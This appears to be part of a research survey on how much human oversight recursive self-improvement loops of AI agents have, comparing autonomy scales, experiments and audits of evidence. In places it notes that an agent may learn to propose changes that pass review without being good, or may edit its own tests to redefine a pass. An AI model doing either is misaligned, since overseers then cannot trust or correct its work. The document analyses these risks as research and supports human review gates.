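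Data on how people use coding agents are consistent with this but don't establish it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study by Anthropic, found that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, more often let it act without approving each step. In the longest sessions, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. Users could be growing complacent, but experienced users also interrupt the agent, which suggests that some of them have moved from approving every step to watching for problems. That may be a better use of their attention if the agent is usually right.

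A laboratory could distinguish between the two explanations by planting faulty but harmless changes among those that human reviewers see, and recording how many they refuse. If the laboratory falsely marked half of the planted changes as passed by the automated reviewer, the difference in refusals between the two halves would measure automation bias. The laboratory should also repeat the test after a few hundred ordinary approvals, because reviewers may become less alert over time.

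### Gates that rarely refuse

A reviewer who rarely refuses a change can still influence what gets proposed, because proposers may anticipate the reviewer's decisions. An engineer who expects a strict review tests the code first. An agent can adapt too, if its training or records include past decisions. The Infinity Machine, for example, uses its operator's ratings of runs as good or bad when it chooses what to try next. As a proposer learns a reviewer's standards, refusals become rarer even though the reviewer's influence grows. The agent may also learn to propose changes that pass review without being good.

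Researchers could test whether human review deters an agent from proposing worse changes by telling it, in a random half of runs, that nobody will review its changes, and comparing its proposals in the two halves. If the proposals were equally good, review would have no deterrent effect on that agent.

Stopping one very harmful change can also justify a gate. Suppose 199 changes are each worth 1 unit and one more would do 1,000 units of harm. Accepting all 200 gives a net loss of 801. A gate that refuses only the harmful one gives a gain of 199, yet its decisions carry at most 9 bits of information. In a self-improvement loop, every later version might inherit the harmful change. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues on similar grounds that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", because nobody is certain that the systems' aims are the intended ones.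 This is a good reason to keep a gate, but it relies on the reviewer recognising the one bad change after approving many good ones, when automation bias would do the most damage.

### Veto and authorship

Someone who can only refuse changes is limited to what the system proposes, as Darwin's pigeon breeders were limited to the variations that turned up. Enough refusals may eventually steer a self-improvement loop, but slowly, because each yes or no carries at most one bit of information. Written English carries roughly one bit per letter, so two sentences of instructions can convey as much as 200 decisions in which approval and refusal are equally likely.

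Studies of human involvement often don't separate human evaluation from human guidance. Liu and colleagues, for instance, put both in a single category, human-steered feedback. Lenat provided both for Eurisko, since he pruned its rules and had written many of them.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. If engineers also let Claude decide what to do, and only approved or rejected its changes, they might approve as many changes as before but would contribute much less to the result.

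The operator of the Infinity Machine could veto parked changes but never did. He contributed mainly by writing material for the agents. After each session he updated their notes on what others had already measured, which were the main way agents learned from the previous session. When the agents made no progress on a problem about simulating quantum computers, he replaced the list of search strategies they could use. In the next session, they found a way to write a certain quantum state as a sum of ten simple ones, where the best published method needed twelve. *Infinity Machine* counts the new list as the operator's work and not as self-improvement, because it never went through the gate.

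## Scales of autonomy and surveys of published loops

Several groups have tried to sum up human involvement in a single grade of autonomy, even though that involvement can take different forms. A person can refuse a harmful change without influencing what the system proposes next, or write a scoring rule that shapes every change without reviewing any of them.

Engineers graded other kinds of automation long before this. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, listed ten levels. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if a person approves. At level 6 it tells the person about the action early enough for them to stop it. At level 10 it does the whole job if it decides the job needs doing, and decides whether to tell anyone. From level 5 up, the levels differ mostly in what the person can prevent or find out.

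The best-known scale of this kind is J3016, in which the engineering society SAE grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car drives without such help under set conditions, such as one city in good weather, and at level 5 it does so anywhere.

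Both scales assume that the machine is the same after the job as before it. In a self-improvement loop, the job changes the machine that will do the next job, so an error that nobody stops can persist in every later version. The system may also change the parts that check its work. Unlike a level 4 car, which can't change what counts as a collision, an agent that can edit its own tests can change what counts as a pass. Driving also has one main supervisor, the driver, whereas different people, rules and programs can make the choices in a loop, so a system can propose every change itself and still have no control over the scoring.

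Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports an older definition that has no levels. Under this definition, a self-improving system is autonomous if it is free from the influence of its original designers, and has *bounded* autonomy if it cannot modify some of its elements. The self-editing agents of 2025 and 2026 therefore have bounded autonomy at most, because people kept them from changing at least the evaluator or the rule for replacing it.

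*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises Yampolskiy's own scale, which has three levels, none of which refers to people. A system at the first level changes its own code, whether or not this helps. At the second it performs better within a fixed framework, and at the third it gets better at improving itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang put virtually all current agents at the second level and think that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third.

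### The current scales

Chen, Wang and Qu grade loop closure by asking who validates an improvement:

- **Human in the loop:** a person reviews each change.
- **Human on the loop:** an automatic signal, such as a test result, guides the changes, but people audit the outcomes and control deployment.
- **Closed loop:** the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review.

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) bases its scale on the SAE levels and adds criteria: who proposes, applies and validates changes, whether the system can rewrite its own improver, and whether its gains extend beyond a narrow set of tasks. At L1 people do everything. At L2 the system proposes changes, but people validate and apply them. At L3 the system does all of this itself, with an improver that it can't change. At L4 it also rewrites the improver, within a limited domain, and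 at L5 its ability to improve carries over to broad and changing domains. On this scale, a system validates its own changes before it can rewrite its improver, but Eurisko, Lenat's program from the early 1980s, rewrote some of its rules for finding rules while a person was still deleting the bad ones.

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026), a survey by Duan, Liu and colleagues, also calls its top level L5. At this level, the system revises its own improvement mechanism. Lu explains that the survey splits L5 in two. A system reaches *structural* L5 if its changes to the mechanism persist and later generations use them. To reach *effective* L5, it must also produce demonstrably better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. The split is useful because a system could have complete control of its improvement mechanism and make it worse. Duan and colleagues consider it an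 open question whether gains accumulate reliably across generations.

For robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, assign levels from L0 to L5 with four questions:

1. Does the system keep a change that it drew from its own experience?
2. Does the change affect how the robot does its tasks, or how it improves?
3. Does the gain appear on the same task only, or on different tasks too?
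4. Does the final system score higher than the first?

L1 and L2 cover gains on the same task, with a fixed improver at L1 and a changing one at L2. L3 and L4 repeat this distinction for gains across tasks. A task counts as different only if it needs a different sequence of skills. Picking up a cup that has moved is the same task, but fetching it from a closed cabinet is a new one, because the robot has to open the door. L5 requires each revised improver to produce better systems than its predecessor did from the same starting point and budget. An evaluator that the robot can't read or modify judges the gains. Zhou and colleagues conclude that published work has not yet demonstrated recursive self-improvement in robots.

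They also assign L0 to any workflow whose lasting changes depend on people intervening or labeling data during improvement. This keeps human help from counting as autonomy, but it gives a robot that learns a great deal from occasional corrections the same grade as one that learns nothing.

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, instead grade the evidence. At L0, an adaptation disappears when the task ends. At L1, the system retains a gain that helps in later attempts. At L2, it revises part of its improver and uses the revision in later updates. At L3, a controlled comparison shows that the revised improver does better. They record human involvement separately, so an assisted robot can have a higher evidence level than an unattended simulation. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* similarly separates systems that only have the mechanisms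 for recursion from those with uncontrolled or controlled results.

In *Vision in the Era of Agents*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) define another L0–L3 scale, for agents that work with images and video. At L3, the agent must use an improver that has been revised, though the procedure that revises it may stay fixed. They grade several methods that other researchers call recursive self-improvement at L2, because the part that updates the agent never changes.

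These scales use the same numbers for very different things.

| Scale | What level 3 means |
|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's levels | The system gets better at improving |
| *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* | The system changes itself without people, but its improver is fixed |
| Zhou and colleagues, for robots | Gains extend to new tasks, with a fixed improver |
| Chen, Ge and colleagues, for visual agents | The system revises its improver and uses the revision |
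| Han and colleagues, for physical AI | A controlled comparison shows that the revised improver is better |

A "level 3" system may therefore be one that cannot change its improver, or one whose changes to its improver have been shown to work under controlled conditions.

### A robot arm tries to climb the levels

In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (November 2026), Yang and Xu tested how far a simple system could get on the robot scale. A language model that they never retrained controlled a simulated six-axis arm through nine basic tools, with at most 14 turns per task. The system could change only the general rules and facts about the arm in the text the model read. The rules could not contain numbers, and each fact had to cite the measurement behind it.

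In each round, a second model read the records of failed tasks and rewrote the rules and facts. A program rejected any text that broke the format, then tested the old and new versions three times on validation tasks. It kept the new version if it passed at least three more attempts than the old one and was no less safe.

The system reached L3. Over five runs, the versions it kept passed 18 to 42 more of 99 attempts at unfamiliar kinds of task than the first version did. Yang and Xu found that it had learned mainly to finish in fewer requests. A human-written description of the arm helped little, and the savings did not carry over to the one other model they tried. The experimenters probably influenced the direction of improvement, since they set the request budget and, in the third version of their procedure, instructed the second model to find ways of doing the same work with fewer requests.

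For L4, the system had to rewrite those instructions. Its first attempt filled them with tips for operating this particular arm. Yang and Xu then added a check that the instructions named nothing specific to the robot, and one rewrite passed. That rewrite led to better versions in fresh runs, but each set of instructions had only three runs, so the difference could have been chance.

The attempt at L5 failed a safety criterion that Yang and Xu had fixed in advance. Versions produced with the new instructions let the arm touch the table in two test attempts, while those produced with the old ones never did. Across all the tests, improved versions caused all seven contacts. Each time, the same part of the finger hit the table. That part sits 12 mm below the tip position that the tools report, so the agent could not detect the problem. Yang and Xu conclude that the software controlling the arm's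 motion has to enforce the clearance.

They openly report their own changes between runs but don't count them towards any level. But the only successful rewrite came after they had added the check, so a human choice may have decided whether the system took its one step towards L4, and the grade does not reflect this. Several more attempts without the check would show whether the system could have avoided the drift by itself.

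### A map of 1,250 papers

Most published loops involve some human oversight, according to the largest survey. Chen, Wang and Qu collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026. They sorted 393 under improvement during use, 340 under training, 318 under evaluators and 139 under automated research. The other 60 covered theory, limits and safety. They place nearly all of the papers in the middle degree of loop closure, where an automatic signal guides the changes and people audit the results. Closed loops are rare, especially ones that revise their own evaluators or conduct research.

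The sorting was approximate. It relied largely on keywords in titles and abstracts, and one person made the corrections. About one in seven of the 379 papers added in a second search was only loosely relevant. It is also hard to tell from an abstract whether anyone reviewed the changes. The survey excludes AI companies' unpublished work, which may include the most autonomous systems.

The middle category is also very broad. Researchers who publish a loop have nearly always looked at its results and decided what to do with them, so a survey of papers will tend to find people on the loop whatever happened during the run. SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve could all fit here, although people do quite different things in each.

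Chen, Wang and Qu also treat a change in the source of feedback as a change in autonomy. They observe that few recent papers have a model criticise its own reasoning without outside help, since this often fails, and that most now use outside signals such as a database query or a logic solver. They call this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". The loop has become less endogenous in Zenil's terms, because it no longer supplies all of its own evidence, but the new evidence comes from software, so people may do no more of the work than before.

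Their ranking of evaluators avoids this problem because it is based on reliability rather than on who is in charge. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, rank first, and a model's unaided judgement of itself ranks last. Loops with more reliable evaluators have shown stronger improvement. This may be partly because a reliable evaluator makes improvement easier to demonstrate, so real gains in fields without one could go unnoticed. Developers evidently prefer tasks that a machine can check. Tan and colleagues found that 69% of 45 systems used a target such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical objective.

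The ranking also helps explain what people still do in these loops. Chen, Wang and Qu divide setting research directions into verifying whether an idea worked, which better evaluators could increasingly do without people, and choosing what is worth evaluating. The ranking doesn't measure that choice, and neither do their degrees of loop closure, which take the objective as given. A loop could therefore become fully closed while people still chose everything it worked on.

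### An audit of the evidence

High grades on several of these scales require evidence that the improver itself got better. To check how often researchers report such evidence, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched titles and abstracts for *recursive self-improvement* and close variants. They found 173 papers posted by 17 October 2026, more than half of them since the start of September. Of these, 114 described and tested a working loop, and 90 called their own system recursive self-improvement.

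An AI assistant read the full texts and proposed answers to each question about each study. A human coder then independently answered the same questions for 30 randomly chosen studies. The two disagreed 177 times, and a third reader, who did not know which answers came from whom, sided with the human in 174 of those cases. The figures from the human-checked sample are therefore more trustworthy, though the sample is small.

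| What the studies of recursive self-improvement report | All 90 | Human-checked sample |
|---|---|---|
| A test on tasks that played no part in selecting versions | 60% | 45% |
| Tests of at least two reruns of the whole loop | 22% | 14% |

Without such tests, a loop can appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose that it scores *N* proposals, none of them better than the starting version, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, the expected number of accepted proposals is

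$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1}\frac{1}{i}$$

This comes to 4.2 for 99 proposals. On average, the best score will also be about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise above the starting score, although nothing has improved. AIDE², the system in which one research agent rewrites another, accepted seven of about 100 rewrites. Under these assumptions, a loop without real improvement would accept seven or more about one time in nine, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that they helped. Real loops don't fully meet the assumptions because they usually score every version on the same tasks, which makes the errors correlated.

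Researchers can't tell from a normal run whether the improver has become better, because each version of it works only on the system that exists at that point. If any improver would raise an early system's score by 0.1 and a later system's by 0.8, the gains would grow from 0.1 to 0.8 even if the improver never became more effective. A swap test avoids this problem by starting the earlier and later improvers from the same system, as in the test of MetaRSI-v1.

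Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, which usually favoured the proposed process, but only 4 used identical starting points and a matched budget. Few published systems could therefore even be candidates for the top grade on Han and colleagues' evidence scale, or for effective L5.

The search missed systems whose developers don't use the phrase, but a separate set of 20 well-known works, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, showed a similar pattern. The audit does not measure human involvement, so a system with a person in every cycle could pass all its tests.

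### Four cases on three scales

The grades below apply three of the scales to cases from earlier sections. They are interpretations of the published criteria and extend Han and colleagues' evidence scale from physical AI to software.

| Case | Loop closure | Five-level standard | Evidence scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Human on the loop | Between L2 and L4 | L2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Closed during a run | L3, partly L4 | L2 |
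| *Hyperagents* | Closed during a run | L4 | L3, with reservations |
| An AI company | Human in the loop | L2 | L2 |

Eurisko is hard to place on the five-level standard. It proposed and applied changes to its own heuristics, including some for finding new heuristics, which fits L4. But L3 already requires a system to validate its changes alone, and Eurisko did not, because Lenat pruned its rules. Its L2 rating on the evidence scale is easier to justify, because it kept new heuristics and used them to guide later searches. On the robot scale it would be L0, since a person intervened throughout.

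No person approved individual changes during a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agents edited the tools they used for further editing, which is part of what L4 requires, but fixed programs diagnosed their failures and chose the parents. The system stays at L2 on the evidence scale because its comparison with a frozen editor was not a swap test, but measured the value of self-modification over a whole run.

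*Hyperagents* gets a higher grade because its meta agent can rewrite itself, and because its test of the original and evolved meta agents on a new task was in effect a swap test. However, the test matched the number of attempts but not the computing power.

The AI company in the table resembles Anthropic in 2026. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers had to check AI-written code line by line, and quoted a researcher saying that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. This puts the company at the lowest degree of loop closure and at L2 on the five-level standard, where that level counts as a precursor to self-improvement. But AI-written code probably affects how the company develops later models, so the company could reasonably get the same grade as the Darwin Gödel Machine on the evidence scale.

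How closed the company's loop is also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system includes the staff, as in Burtsev's definition, nobody outside it reviews the changes, and the company moves from the lowest degree of closure to the highest. Closure also depends on the period considered. The Darwin Gödel Machine was a closed loop during a run, but not over the whole project.

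### One grade or several

Some pairs of systems would be in the same order on any sensible scale. In its main experiments, *Hyperagents* gave its system at least as much freedom at each choice as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, and more in deciding what to edit. Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine have no such fixed order, because Eurisko had more control over its own methods of discovery but a person intervened in its runs. Their order on a single scale would depend on how much weight each kind of freedom was given.

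A number can still be useful if it answers one practical question. Drivers can use the SAE levels to find out when they must watch the road. Loop closure can similarly indicate whether anyone can stop a bad change before it takes effect. A regulator might reasonably care about that more than anything else in the table.

It is much less useful for judging whether people shaped a result. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why. A search program had to repair small logic programs built from seven gates, each of which could be one of three types. It could reach 3⁴ = 81 different programs when allowed to change only the four gates nearest the inputs, and 3⁷ = 2,187 when allowed to change all seven.

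Lu also improved the program's feedback by showing it an example that each failed repair got wrong. With all seven gates open, this cut the average number of checks needed from 1,094 to about 10, but it did not make any more programs reachable, which only the wider permission did. An autonomy grade based on who reviews the changes would be the same in every version of this experiment, even though whoever set the permission determined which problems the program could solve.

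Some surveys already use more than one dimension. Liu and colleagues record what improves separately from what drives the improvement, and divide the drivers into people, the environment, other AI systems and feedback that itself evolves. But a test suite counts as part of the environment even if people wrote it for the experiment, so these categories hide much human selection. Zhou and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues, in another survey, caution against combining independent dimensions into one ladder of autonomy.

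A profile would instead list who or what makes each choice. In the table below, "person" means that someone makes the choice during the process, "rule" means that a rule people set beforehand determines it, and "system" means that the AI makes it.

| Choice | Eurisko | Darwin Gödel Machine | *Hyperagents* | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rule | Rule | Rule | Person |
| What the system may change | Rule | Rule | Rule | Person |
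| How to find and propose changes | System | System and rule | System | System and person |
| How to score changes | Rule | Rule | Rule | Person, rule and system |
| Which changes survive | System and person | Rule | Rule | Person and rule |

The profile helps explain why the grades disagree. The Darwin Gödel Machine looks autonomous on the first scale because rules had replaced people during the run, not because the system had taken over their choices. Eurisko looks less autonomous because Lenat intervened where a modern loop would apply a rule.

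A profile takes longer to read than a number, and it can also mislead. The word "rule" can mean either a broad instruction to keep any agent that still works or a formula that gives half its weight to speed and cost, so the rule itself should accompany the table. The profile should also state its boundary and period, for the same reasons that the grades should.

The profile also doesn't show which choices mattered. To show that, we would have to measure, for each entry, how much the result changes when the choice is made at random or by the system. *Hyperagents* reports such a measurement for its choice of parents, but it is inconclusive. Nobody has published comparable figures for Lenat's pruning or for code review at an AI company.
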